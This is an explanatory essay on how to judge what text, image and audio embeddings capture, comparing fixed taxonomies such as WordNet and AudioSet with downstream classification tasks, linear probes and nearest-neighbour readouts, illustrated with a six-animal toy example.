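# Judging what an embedding captures by downstream tasks instead of a fixed taxonomy

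## What does it mean for an embedding to capture meaning?

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model called an encoder assigns to an input such as a text, an image or a sound. Search engines and recommender systems rely on embeddings because comparing two vectors takes only quick arithmetic, while comparing two documents or photographs directly is hard. This works only to the extent that the vectors reflect what the inputs mean, so people who build or use encoders want to know how much meaning the vectors hold. Even defining a good answer is hard, because "captures meaning" covers several different claims.

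MIT's *Representation Learning*, a chapter from an introductory machine-learning course, describes an encoder as a function that maps an input of d numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, to a vector of k numbers, with k usually smaller than d. The chapter distinguishes the encoder's weights, which are adjusted in training and are the same for every input, from the embedding, which is the vector the encoder outputs for a particular input. An encoder is "frozen" when an evaluator leaves its weights unchanged and uses only the vectors it outputs. The embedding space is the set of all such vectors, along with a measure of distance between them.

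Six animals will serve as a toy example. Imagine an encoder that gives each animal two numbers, where the first tracks how much the animal flies and the second how active it is at night:

| Animal | Flight | Night activity |
|---|---|---|
| Bat | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Owl | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Swallow | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hedgehog | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ostrich | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Real embeddings are harder to read. They often have hundreds of dimensions, and the dimensions come without labels.

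### Comparing two vectors

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. For vectors a and b in two dimensions, it is the square root of (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)², with another squared term under the root for each extra dimension. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

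On the toy set, the bat and the owl are close under both measures, with a Euclidean distance of 0.11 and a cosine similarity above 0.999. The dog's nearest neighbour is the ostrich by Euclidean distance (0.22, against 0.60 for the hedgehog) but the hedgehog by cosine similarity (0.98, against 0.71 for the ostrich). The dog and the hedgehog both have much more night activity than flight, so their vectors point almost the same way, even though the hedgehog's is nearly three times as long.

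Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank neighbours in the same order if every vector has length one. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves this by showing that, for such vectors, cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) uses cosine similarity because Euclidean distance becomes unreliable in spaces with many dimensions, but that is no reason to expect different neighbours when the vectors have length one.

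A deeper problem with both measures is that they depend on the scale of each dimension. Multiplying every flight value in the table by ten loses no information, since dividing by ten restores the old table. But the dog's nearest neighbour becomes the hedgehog by Euclidean distance and the owl by cosine similarity. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) states the general rule that an invertible linear map keeps the information in a set of vectors but can change their cosine similarities.

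This matters more because training doesn't always determine the scale, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*. They studied a simple recommender model that predicts whether a user will like an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Stretching one dimension of the item vectors and shrinking the same dimension of the user vectors to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. Under one common training objective, all these versions are equally good, so the cosine similarities between items are arbitrary. In an extreme case, one permitted choice of scale gives every pair of different items a similarity of zero. The researchers also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five known clusters, and found that the same data gave very different item similarities depending on the scaling. They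 used simulated data because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity to check real results against.

Bouhsine replies that the training objective is at fault. If training itself keeps the item vectors at length one, as many current methods do, they can no longer be freely rescaled, whereas setting their length to one after training is too late. This seems right, but it only makes the similarities unique. A unique similarity can still be a poor measure of likeness in meaning, so someone still has to compare the vectors with something outside them. Steck and colleagues likewise leave open whether a second objective they studied, which does fix the scale, gives the best similarities semantically.

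### What training leaves open

When an encoder is trained on labelled examples, the labels determine which distinctions matter. Much current training uses no labels and relies on a pretext task, which is a prediction problem whose answers are already in the data. The trainer might hide a word in "After the rain, the grass was ____" and have the model predict it, or turn a photograph grey and have the model restore the colours. Contrastive training instead uses pairs, pulling together the vectors of two crops of the same photograph and pushing apart the vectors of different photographs.

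The autoencoder is perhaps the clearest case. An encoder compresses the input from d numbers to k, a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from those k numbers, and training reduces the squared difference between the original and the copy. The compression is essential because, with k equal to d, the two networks could pass the input through unchanged and learn nothing useful.

None of these objectives is defined in terms of meaning. According to MIT's chapter, we can still expect embeddings to capture it because the factors that explain the structure of data are often the ones people find meaningful. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits without labels, for example, places images of the same digit near each other. But a model can use spelling, punctuation and word frequency as well as sense to predict hidden words, and the training loss doesn't show how much of each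 ended up in the vectors.

A lower loss also doesn't reliably mean a more useful encoder. Kolesnikov and colleagues found in 2019 that, across different image models, a lower loss on the pretext task did not imply better accuracy at classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Nozawa and Sato cite this result in *Evaluation Methods for Representation Learning* and add that nobody knows of a universal label-free objective that would guarantee good performance on later tasks. Researchers therefore judge the encoder by how well it performs on those later, "downstream" tasks.

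### Decoding, closeness and inference

People who say that an embedding captures meaning may be making any of three claims, and they don't always say which. They also use the word "meaning" more broadly than philosophers do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which compares embeddings of text, images, sounds and brain recordings, acknowledges this about its own use of the term.

The weakest claim is that some property of the input can be decoded from the vector. This requires a readout, a procedure that turns an embedding into an answer. In the toy set, checking whether the flight value exceeds 0.5 is a readout that picks out the bat, the owl and the swallow. For real embeddings, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes the frozen vectors as input.

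Decodability alone is a very low bar. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the embeddings language models compute for words in context contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, under the mild assumption that the encoder gives different sentences different vectors. Processing a sentence can't add information about it, and under this assumption the encoder loses none. By that standard, the raw text is already a perfect representation, so a good embedding must stand out by how easily a readout can extract the information.

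"Easily" can mean more than one thing. Quigley (2026), in *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations*, tested GloVe and word2vec, two older sets of word vectors that give each word a single embedding of 300 numbers. One test used about 530 everyday nouns and 76 properties that people had listed for them; another used several thousand nouns and their categories in WordNet, a large dictionary-like hierarchy. Given one noun with a property and one without, the typical linear probe scored the noun with the property higher about 95% of the time. No property passed a stricter test, in which a linear formula with an added constant had to return exactly 1 for every noun with the property and exactly 0 for every other noun.

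A small example from the paper shows how both results can hold. Four items sit on a line at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and only the last two have the property. A cut at 2.5 separates the two groups, but no straight-line formula gives the items the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. Quigley reached exact readouts with far fewer than 300 dimensions after adding the truth values to the training objective, so the number of dimensions was not the obstacle. The word vectors were also limited because "bat" has one vector for both the animal and the baseball bat, so any readout gives the same result for both.

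A different claim is that inputs with similar meanings lie close together. This idea has a background in Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces in cognitive science, which treats concepts as regions in a space and similarity as nearness. Researchers also train sentence encoders to place similar sentences close together, using examples of sentences with similar meanings. Being able to decode a property from an embedding doesn't guarantee that similar inputs are close. If the flight values grow tenfold, a readout can still decode flight by moving its threshold from 0.5 to 5, but the dog's nearest neighbours change.

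Something like this happens in real models. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, reviews evidence that embeddings from modern language models are rich in semantic information but that word frequency, capital letters and punctuation can dominate the distances between them. Plisiecki is concerned with psychologists and social scientists, who use the distances themselves as measurements, so it doesn't help them much that a classifier could extract the right information from the embeddings.

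How close two embeddings should be also depends on which similarities count. An owl resembles a bat in its habits and a swallow in its anatomy, and a single distance reflects some weighting of the two.

The most demanding claim is that the representation supports new inferences. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives one way to make this precise. A text rules out some situations and leaves others possible, so each statement about the scene is true, false or undetermined. The paper tests whether a probe can recover those values from the model's vectors, for instance that a chest is empty and that it does not contain a key. The first fact implies the second, so a representation that got the first right and the second wrong would be inconsistent.

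Success on single properties may not be enough to show that an embedding captures meaning. Quigley shows that when the readouts for simple statements are exact, the truth of combinations built with "and", "or" and "not" follows without further training. When each readout is only approximate, errors can accumulate, and a system could pass every probe yet fail an entailment that combines several properties. This is a mathematical result, and the experiments tested only single properties.

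*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's stricter 2023 criteria, under which a system represents a feature only if it uses the information to perform its task. The paper objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes claims about it less general. Even if this objection is right, the criterion is useful when interpreting probes of frozen embeddings. Because the evaluator supplies the probe, its success shows that the evaluator can use the information, but not whether the original model ever did.

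### Semantic richness, taxonomies and proxy tasks

Researchers also talk about how "rich" an embedding is, but the term has no agreed definition. Psycholinguists apply it to words, and *ERP measures of semantic richness* lists several ways to measure it, including how many features people name for a word, how many associated words they produce and how many related senses the word has ("table" has many, "guitar" one). According to *The semantic richness of abstract concepts*, Yap and colleagues found that the number of features helped explain people's performance at deciding whether a string of letters is a word, but the number of senses did not.

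Machine-learning papers often use "richness" in a different sense. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) defines a representation as maximally rich when all its dimensions have the same variance. *Topological Metric for Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2025) measures richness from the shape of the cloud of vectors. Neither measure depends on what the inputs mean, and random noise spread evenly in all directions would score almost perfectly on the equal-variance measure.

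From here on, semantic richness means how many distinctions of meaning an embedding supports and how easily a readout can recover them. The toy embedding makes flight and night activity very easy to recover, but its two numbers leave little room for other distinctions, such as diet or body size.

This definition still needs someone to say which distinctions count, and a taxonomy is one way to do that. *A Random Categorization Model for Hierarchical Taxonomies* (D'Amico, Rabadan and Kleban, 2017) defines a taxonomy as a standardized framework for sorting items into categories. For judging embeddings, the important part is that the list or tree of categories is fixed before anyone looks at the vectors, as with WordNet for words or the AudioSet ontology for sounds.

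The six animals can be grouped in more than one way. The obvious taxonomy is the zoological one, where the bat, the hedgehog and the dog are mammals, and the owl, the swallow and the ostrich are birds. Sorting by flight puts the bat with the owl and the swallow, and sorting by night activity puts it with the owl and the hedgehog.

People do sort animals in these other ways. Alcántara-Salinas, Ellen and colleagues (2013), in *Alternative ways of representing Zapotec and Cuicatec folk classification of birds*, gave 33 photographs of animals to 28 people in a Zapotec village in Oaxaca, Mexico, and asked them to make piles by overall similarity, without telling them what criteria to use. Flight was the most important feature. The owl ended up near the bat, since villagers regard both as omens and both are active at night. The great curassow, which mostly walks, was separate from the other birds,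 and some people don't count it as a bird. The Zapotec language also has named groups for animals that live by night, on the ground or in the air, and these groups mix birds with other animals. An evaluator who graded the toy encoder by zoology would mark the closeness of bat and owl as a mistake, even though it matches the villagers' piles.

An evaluator can fix a taxonomy and measure how well the embedding space matches it. This makes the standard explicit and encoders easy to compare, but distinctions outside the taxonomy earn no credit and may count as errors. Alternatively, the evaluator can use proxy tasks, whose measurable scores stand in for a quality that nobody can measure directly, in this case the capture of meaning. The evaluator freezes the encoder, attaches a readout and scores its answers on tasks such as telling favourable reviews from hostile ones or finding the document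 that answers a question. Such tasks can draw on distinctions that no single taxonomy contains, but the evidence is less direct, because a readout can also score well by using something in the vectors that merely correlates with the right answer.

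## What does a fixed taxonomy measure, and what does it miss?

Evaluating an embedding against a fixed taxonomy tests whether items from similar categories have close vectors. Each test item has a category, and the taxonomy's tree determines how similar any two categories are.

For images, the usual taxonomy is WordNet, which links tens of thousands of concepts by the relation "is a kind of". ImageNet's classes come from WordNet. For sounds, the usual choice is the AudioSet ontology, a tree of 632 sound categories that comes with a large set of labelled YouTube clips.

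### From a tree to a score

Most people would say that a dog is more like a cat than like a trout. To get a number for this out of a taxonomy, take a small tree with 16 concepts:

- thing
  - animal
    - mammal: dog, cat, horse
    - fish: trout, salmon
  - plant
    - tree: oak, pine
    - flower: rose, tulip

Lin similarity, which Dekang Lin proposed in 1998, depends on how much of the tree each concept covers. Let p(c) be the share of all concepts that are either c itself or somewhere below it. Here p is 1 for "thing", 4/16 for "mammal" and 1/16 for "dog". If c is the lowest common ancestor of a and b, meaning the most specific concept that covers both, then

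Lin(a, b) = 2 log p(c) / (log p(a) + log p(b))

The information content of c is −log p(c), measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Learning that something is a "thing" rules nothing out, so "thing" has zero bits. Learning that it is a "dog" narrows 16 concepts down to one, so "dog" has 4 bits. Lin similarity is the share of the information in a and b that they have in common. "Dog" and "cat" have 4 bits each, and their shared category, "mammal", has 2, so their similarity is (2 × 2)/(4 + 4), or 0.5.

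Barz and Denzler (2018), in *Hierarchy-based Image Embeddings for Semantic Image Retrieval*, use a simpler measure based on height, which is the longest path from a concept to the bottom of the tree. They divide the height of the common ancestor by the height of the whole tree and subtract the result from one.

| Pair | Lowest common ancestor | Lin similarity | Height-based similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
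| Dog, cat | Mammal | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Dog, trout | Animal | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Dog, oak | Thing | 0 | 0 |

The two measures agree on the order of the pairs but not on the size of the gaps. Lin similarity also depends on how thoroughly the editors filled in the rest of the tree. If they added 16 more kinds of flower, the Lin similarity of dog and cat would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, while the height-based measure would stay the same.

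Hierarchical precision uses these similarities to grade an embedding. The evaluator takes one photograph as a query and ranks the others by how close their embeddings are to the query's. The score is the sum of the tree similarities between the query's category and those of the first k results, divided by the largest sum any ordering could give.

Suppose the query shows a dog and the collection holds one picture each of another dog, a cat, a trout and an oak. One encoder ranks the dog first and the cat second, and another ranks the dog first and the oak second. If only dogs count as correct, both encoders have one right answer in their top two. The height-based similarities instead give the dog 1, the cat 0.67 and the oak 0. The first encoder's sum is 1.67, which is the best possible, so it scores 1. The second encoder's sum is 1, so it scores 1/1.67, or about 0.6.

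A high score of this kind means that an embedding agrees with the tree, but an embedding can come to agree more with the tree while getting worse at identifying the exact class. Barz and Denzler assigned each class a fixed position, chosen so that the dot products between positions equalled the tree similarities, and trained networks to place each image near the position for its class. On ImageNet, average hierarchical precision over the first 250 results rose to 0.79, from 0.71 for an ordinary classifier's embeddings, but accuracy at naming the exact class fell from 74% to 49%. Some of that drop may have come from the way the new network named classes, which was to find the nearest class position. Adding a classification objective brought accuracy back up to 69% and raised hierarchical precision to 0.82.

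### What a fixed key makes possible

A fixed taxonomy comes from outside the data, so it can expose mistakes in class similarities learned from images alone. Barz and Denzler describe an earlier network that learned similarities this way and treated pears as similar to bottles, because the two often share a shape and a colour.

A fixed taxonomy also stays the same from year to year, so new models can be compared with older ones. *AudioFM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a new audio encoder with models going back to 2022 on AudioSet's categories. The measure is mean average precision, which is high when a model ranks clips that contain a sound above clips that don't. After fine-tuning, in which the encoder's weights change too, the new model scored 50.2 out of 100, against a published 47.3 for AudioMAE from 2022.

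However, the test data can change even when the list of categories doesn't, because YouTube videos disappear. When Li and colleagues retested the older models on the remaining clips, AudioMAE scored 46.5 and BEATs, a 2023 model, dropped from 48.0 to 46.7. The published numbers therefore understated the progress since 2022.

I think the best argument for taxonomies is that they let researchers control how unfamiliar a test is.

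*Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) tested how well embeddings from encoders trained on images from 1,000 ImageNet classes work for other concepts. Earlier tests had mostly chosen the new concepts arbitrarily.

They started with the full ImageNet collection of 21,841 concepts and removed the training classes and all their ancestors. For example, they removed "cat" because "tiger cat" was a training class. Further filtering left 5,146 concepts. They ranked these by their highest Lin similarity to any training class and divided the ranking into five levels of 1,000 concepts each. Then they froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings at every level.

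All 31 models lost accuracy as the concepts became more distant from the training classes, and their ranking changed. Two vision transformers clearly beat ResNet-50, a standard older network of similar size, on the training classes but fell slightly behind it on the most distant concepts. Several encoders trained without labels gained on ResNet-50 as the distance grew. An evaluator who tested only the training classes would have missed both shifts.

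The levels might simply have differed in difficulty, so Sariyildiz and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each one. The frozen embeddings fell further behind the fine-tuned network as distance from the training classes grew, which suggests that this distance was at least part of the cause. Other similarity measures, including one based on word vectors, gave similar results. The design is harder to use for encoders trained on web images, because nobody can be sure which concepts were absent from their training data, and Sariyildiz and colleagues gave this warning about the four such models in their study.

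### Word meanings are not objects

WordNet was built to organize the meanings of words, which causes problems when people use it to judge images. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests whether a model that has learned "dog" from some breeds recognizes others. This requires grouping ImageNet's classes into broader ones, which WordNet seemed to provide.

WordNet lists "umbrella" and "roof" together as kinds of "covering", although they look very different. Its level of detail is also uneven, with 25 times as many entries under "dog" as under "cat". Because "dog" covers more of the tree, it has less information content, so Lin similarity rates two dog breeds whose closest shared category is "dog" as less alike than two cat breeds whose closest shared category is "cat".

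Santurkar and colleagues rebuilt the WordNet tree by hand. They grouped objects by appearance, put categories of similar specificity at the same depth, and dropped some classes that didn't fit. To check the result, they showed people photographs from two unnamed groups and asked them to sort new photographs into one or the other. People sorted more accurately with the rebuilt groups than with groups taken directly from WordNet.

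This is good evidence that the new tree suits object recognition better. It doesn't show that the old grouping was wrong for every purpose, since umbrellas and roofs share a function. An embedding that placed them close together would score lower under the rebuilt tree for capturing a real similarity.

Some concepts also have more than one parent. *Do I look like a "cat.n.01" to you?* (Moskvoretskii, Lobanova and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of milk, which is both a beverage and a dairy product. In Barz and Denzler's example, a golf cart is both a vehicle and a piece of golf equipment, so it is close to both cars and golf balls, even though cars and golf balls are far from each other.

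If a golf cart is 0.2 from a car and 0.2 from a golf ball in an ordinary space, the car and the ball can be at most 0.4 apart. No arrangement of points can reproduce distances that put them further apart than that, so an embedding scored against such distances would lose points however well it represented golf carts.

### Missing categories

Li and colleagues had to work around gaps in AudioSet when they tested their audio encoder on recordings from people's homes. The recordings came from *RealDESED* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2026), which collected 5,710 of them from 652 participants and marked where 15 common household sounds occurred.

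The test used a classifier trained on AudioSet, with no further training on the home recordings, so the researchers had to match each household sound to AudioSet's categories. Some matches were easy, such as "toilet flushing" with "toilet flush". For the sound of a wardrobe or drawer, they took the higher of the scores for "cupboard open or close" and "drawer open or close". Coffee machines, light switches and the opening or closing of windows had no direct counterpart, so the researchers left them out and tested 12 of the 15 classes.

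The model's mean average precision on those 12 sounds was 79.9, higher than that of any other encoder in the comparison. Its average over all 15 could have been anywhere from about 64, if it scored zero on the other three, to about 84, if it scored perfectly on them. The comparison between encoders is still fair for the 12 sounds, but it doesn't cover the other three. The embeddings may still capture those sounds, and someone could test this for coffee machines by training a new readout on labelled examples.

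Gaps also affect tests of text embeddings. Vasilakis, Bittner and Pauwels (2024), in *Evaluation of pretrained language models on music understanding*, tested six sentence encoders on the music branches of AudioSet's label tree. They formed triplets of labels in which the first was closer in the tree to the second than to the third. An encoder got a triplet right if its embedding of the first label also had a higher cosine similarity to the second than to the third. The encoders averaged between 62% and 76%, depending on the encoder and on whether the labels were instruments or genres, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

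The researchers had to remove by hand the triplets that were ambiguous or too hard to judge, and they acknowledge that their own knowledge of Western music shaped the choice. The tree has no entry for the viola, and opera is its only category of classical music. Instruments and genres are on separate branches, so the tree also can't represent the connection between guitars and rock, and an encoder that had learned this connection wouldn't score higher for it.

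### Several valid groupings

The cases so far involve flaws in particular taxonomies, but Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, found a problem that remains even when the taxonomy has no flaws. They created Clevr-4, a set of computer-generated images that each show between one and ten objects. The images vary in the texture, shape, colour and number of objects, with ten possible values for each. These values are chosen independently, so knowing an image's shape category does not help predict its colour category. The same images can therefore be grouped in four equally valid ways.

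The researchers took the embeddings from ten existing encoders and had a standard algorithm, k-means, sort them into ten clusters of nearby vectors. They then matched the clusters to the ten categories of each attribute in the most favourable way and counted the share of images that ended up in the right category. Random clusters would score about 10%. These are the results for four of the encoders:

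| Encoder | Texture | Shape | Colour | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 11.6% | 98.1% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 12.4% | 78.7% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| SWaV | 13.1% | 65.5% | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| MAE | 15.1% | 13.5% | 64.7% | 13.9% |

DINOv2 was almost perfect when the correct answers were based on shape, but close to chance when they were based on colour. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, was close to chance on shape and far better than DINOv2 on colour. It was the only one of the ten encoders that did not favour shape.

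The low scores partly follow from the high ones. Each encoder yields only one set of clusters in this test, and clusters that match the shapes perfectly must be close to random with respect to colour. DINOv2's 98.1% on shape therefore makes its 11.6% on colour almost unavoidable. The low colour score means that shape dominates the distances between the vectors. A trained readout might still recover colour from them.

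But the preference can matter in practice. When Vaze and colleagues trained models to discover categories from partial labels, a model starting from DINOv2 reached 87% on colour, while a much smaller network with no earlier training reached 97%. The smaller network also did better on number, at 68% against 51%.

Clevr-4 is an extreme case, because attributes in real photographs are often correlated. Bananas are usually yellow, so grouping fruit by shape also groups it partly by colour. But most real collections have labels for only one grouping, which makes the problem hard to notice. On a standard set of bird photographs, DINOv2's clusters matched the species labels 68% of the time, but that result doesn't show which other groupings the embedding might support.

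### Would a better taxonomy help?

A better or larger taxonomy would solve some of these problems. The rebuilt BREEDS tree shows that people can fix bad groupings, and AudioSet's maintainers could add a category for coffee machines, although someone would then have to label recordings of them.

Coverage can also grow. According to Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the first version of ImageNet had pictures for 5,247 of WordNet's roughly 80,000 concepts, and the later version, with 21,841 concepts, covers only about a quarter. They used image generators to produce pictures for all of WordNet. This works better for some concepts than for others. For example, it is unclear what a picture of "landscape" should show when the word means a broad mental viewpoint.

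Relations between branches are harder to add. Vasilakis and colleagues recommend moving from a tree to a richer database such as WordNet, which could connect guitars with rock. But additional links create more cases like the golf cart, where the distances in the taxonomy are inconsistent with one another. Every revision also reduces the stability that made the taxonomy useful, because scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable until someone reruns the older encoders.

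A larger taxonomy doesn't determine which grouping should matter. An evaluator could score Clevr-4 embeddings on all four attributes and take the average, which gives DINOv2 33.5% and MAE 26.8%. This treats the attributes as equally important, and many users would disagree. Someone looking for the same car in different photographs may care a lot about colour, and someone estimating the size of a crowd needs the embedding to capture number.

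Real images allow many more groupings than four. *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era* (Barz and Denzler, 2020) discusses a painting of a woman looking out of a castle window. It could count as a picture of a maid, a sunlit room, daydreaming or melancholy, and someone searching with it might want more pictures of any of these. A taxonomy could list all of them and still not determine which pictures should be closest to this one, because that depends on what the embedding is for. Proxy tasks make the purpose explicit, although their labels usually come from somebody's list of categories too.

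## How does a classification task test an embedding?

A classification task tests whether a simple classifier can sort inputs into labelled groups from their embeddings alone. The labels might record whether a film review is favourable, or which bird a photograph shows. Each task has its own categories, so someone who cares about colour as well as shape can add a colour task without changing the shape task.

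### From encoder to score

*Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026) used a classification task to test whether eleven text encoders capture the difference between praise and criticism in sentences from film reviews. The steps are much the same for images and sounds.

The evaluator starts by freezing the encoder. Fine-tuning usually gives higher scores, but it changes the embeddings under test. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced the image encoder CLIP, gives the usual reason for preferring frozen tests, which is that fine-tuning can make up for weaknesses in the original representation and so hide them. In *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026) scored several encoders both frozen and fine-tuned on GLUE, a standard set of English-language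 tasks. NeoBERT, an existing encoder, averaged 88.8 after fine-tuning but only 58.7 when frozen. Their own encoder, CrossBERT, averaged 86.6 and 73.8, so freezing reversed the order. Anyone who plans to fine-tune would still have reason to pick NeoBERT.

The evaluator then runs every input through the encoder and stores the vectors. Many encoders output one vector for each word or image patch, which the evaluator must combine, often by averaging. The score also depends on which layer the vectors come from. One BERT model that Dervishi and colleagues trained scored 67.4 with vectors from its last layer and 70.2 with vectors from three layers earlier. A low score can therefore reflect how the evaluator extracted the vectors as well as what the encoder learned.

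The evaluator then splits the labelled items into a training set for fitting the readout and a test set for scoring it. Many evaluators also set aside a validation set for choosing settings. Moghadasi used 4,000 training sentences and 872 test sentences. Related items should stay on the same side of the split. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which tests encoders for recordings of brain activity, keeps each patient's recordings together where it can identify the patients. Otherwise a readout could succeed by recognizing the patient instead of the illness. Similarly, Jastrzebski, Leśniak and Czarnecki (2017), in *How to evaluate word embeddings?*, found that readouts for word analogies overfitted easily when the training and test questions shared words, even if no whole question appeared in both.

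Finally, the evaluator fits the readout on the training set and counts how many test items it classifies correctly. The simplest baseline for this accuracy is guessing the most common label every time. On one encoder from 2026, Moghadasi's readout was 62.9 percentage points more accurate than this baseline at classifying news stories by topic, but 1.6 points less accurate at classifying hate speech. The hate speech result gives no evidence that the embeddings encode that distinction in a form the readout could use.

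### Linear probes and nearest neighbours

A linear probe scores each class with a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates and predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, the boundary between them is a straight line if the embedding has two coordinates and a flat surface if it has more.

Dervishi and colleagues fit their probes by ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimize

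‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of X is the embedding of one training item. The matching row of Y has a 1 in the column for the item's class and a 0 everywhere else. The squared double bars stand for the sum of the squared entries, so the first term measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty (called regularization) matters because an embedding can have more coordinates than there are training items. Many sets of weights then fit the training labels perfectly, and some rely on accidents of the sample. The penalty favours small weights, which tend to depend less on such accidents. Ridge regression also has an exact solution, W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix, so fitting is fast. Dervishi and colleagues tried several values of λ because the results on small datasets were very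 sensitive to it.

Logistic regression is a common alternative. It turns the class scores into probabilities and chooses weights that give the correct labels a high probability. *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* (Römer and Dickscheid, 2026) uses it with the same kind of penalty, after rescaling every coordinate to the same spread.

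The nearest-neighbour rule has no weights to fit. It finds the k training items whose embeddings are closest to the test item's and predicts the most common label among them. In some versions, closer neighbours count for more. *Breaking feature collapse in self-supervised time series encoders* (2026) uses five neighbours and gives each a vote of exp(c/0.07), where c is its cosine similarity to the test item, so one neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 outweighs four with a similarity of 0.8.

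A linear probe tests whether a linear classifier can predict a property from the embedding, while the nearest-neighbour rule tests whether items with the same label lie close together.

### The six animals as a test

The toy embedding, with its values for flight and night activity, shows how much the result depends on these choices. Suppose we classify each animal in turn by giving it the label of its nearest neighbour, by Euclidean distance, among the other five. The bat and the owl are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the dog and the ostrich. The swallow's nearest neighbour is the owl, and the hedgehog's is the dog.

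For the question "mammal or bird?", only the swallow and the hedgehog get the right label, for a score of 2 out of 6. Neighbours picked at random would average 2.4. For "does it fly?", all six are right. For "is it active at night?", four are right, with errors on the swallow and the hedgehog. These are the number of correct answers out of six for this readout and three others:

| Question | Nearest neighbour (Euclidean) | Nearest neighbour (cosine) | Line fitted to all six | Line fitted to the other five |
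|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal or bird? | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Does it fly? | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Is it active at night? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

With the Euclidean rule, the same vectors look excellent for some questions and useless for others. The result depends just as much on the readout. A threshold of 0.5 on the night-activity scale separates the two groups perfectly, while the nearest-neighbour rule makes two mistakes. With cosine similarity, the embedding looks equally good on all three questions.

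No straight line can classify more than 5 of the 6 animals correctly as mammals or birds, because the owl lies just inside the triangle formed by the bat, the hedgehog and the dog. Any line with all three mammals on one side has the owl on that side too.

The third column comes from fitting and scoring a line on the same six animals, so it shows only that the groups are separable. To find out whether a line generalizes, you have to test it on an animal that played no part in the fitting. The last column does this, using lines fitted by least squares. Flight and night activity still score 6, but mammal or bird drops from 5 to 2. (The drop is partly an effect of the tiny sample, because removing a mammal leaves the mammals outnumbered three to two.)

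Labels also become easier to separate as the number of coordinates grows. There are 64 ways to divide six animals between two labels, and with two coordinates a line can reproduce 32 of them. With five or more coordinates, a flat boundary can reproduce all 64, including meaningless ones, unless the points happen to line up in a special way. A probe on an embedding with hundreds of coordinates therefore needs to be tested on held-out items.

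### Disagreement in real encoders

Moghadasi found the same kind of disagreement in the sentiment tests. The best linear probe used the embeddings of Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a large text encoder from 2025, and classified 91.3% of the sentences correctly. But when Moghadasi ranked the other sentences by their cosine similarity to each test sentence, those with the same sentiment were only weakly concentrated near the top, as measured by an average precision of 64.3 out of 100. Of the eleven encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked first by probe accuracy and sixth by average precision.

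The direction separating praise from criticism accounts for only 4.3% of the variance in Qwen's embeddings. A probe can rely on that direction alone, while cosine similarity adds up all the coordinates, most of which vary with other things. Moghadasi suggests that the share is so small because training pulls together sentences on the same topic, such as "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful".

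The size of the gap is harder to interpret because, as Moghadasi acknowledges, accuracy and average precision are not on the same scale. Average precision also depends on the order of the whole collection, so a vote among the few nearest sentences might do better than one would expect from the score of 64.3.

Jastrzebski and colleagues tested whether word embeddings contain relations such as "is an instance of". The standard readout, which adds and subtracts word vectors and looks for the nearest word, was right about 1% of the time. A small neural network trained on examples of the relation reached 26% with the same kinds of embeddings. Someone who used only the standard readout would have concluded that the relation was missing.

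In other studies, the choice of readout made little difference to how encoders ranked. *GENEB* (2026) compared eleven models of genetic sequences on 13 tasks, using both linear probes and small neural networks. The two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.964, where 1 means an identical order. *Less Is More* (2026), which compares ways of selecting satellite images for training, found that nearest-neighbour results largely agreed with linear probes. So a ranking of encoders on familiar tasks may well hold with a different readout, but a claim that an embedding lacks some property needs support from more than one readout.

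### Few labels, or only their names

Few-shot probing trains a classifier on only a few examples per class. *MIEB* (Xiao, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 130 image-embedding tasks, fits a logistic regression to 16 examples per class by default. MMTEB, a large benchmark for text embeddings, uses between 8 and 16, according to *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). With such small training sets, testing many encoders takes little compute. The test is also stricter, because a classifier trained on fewer examples is less likely to pick up a weak signal among hundreds of coordinates.

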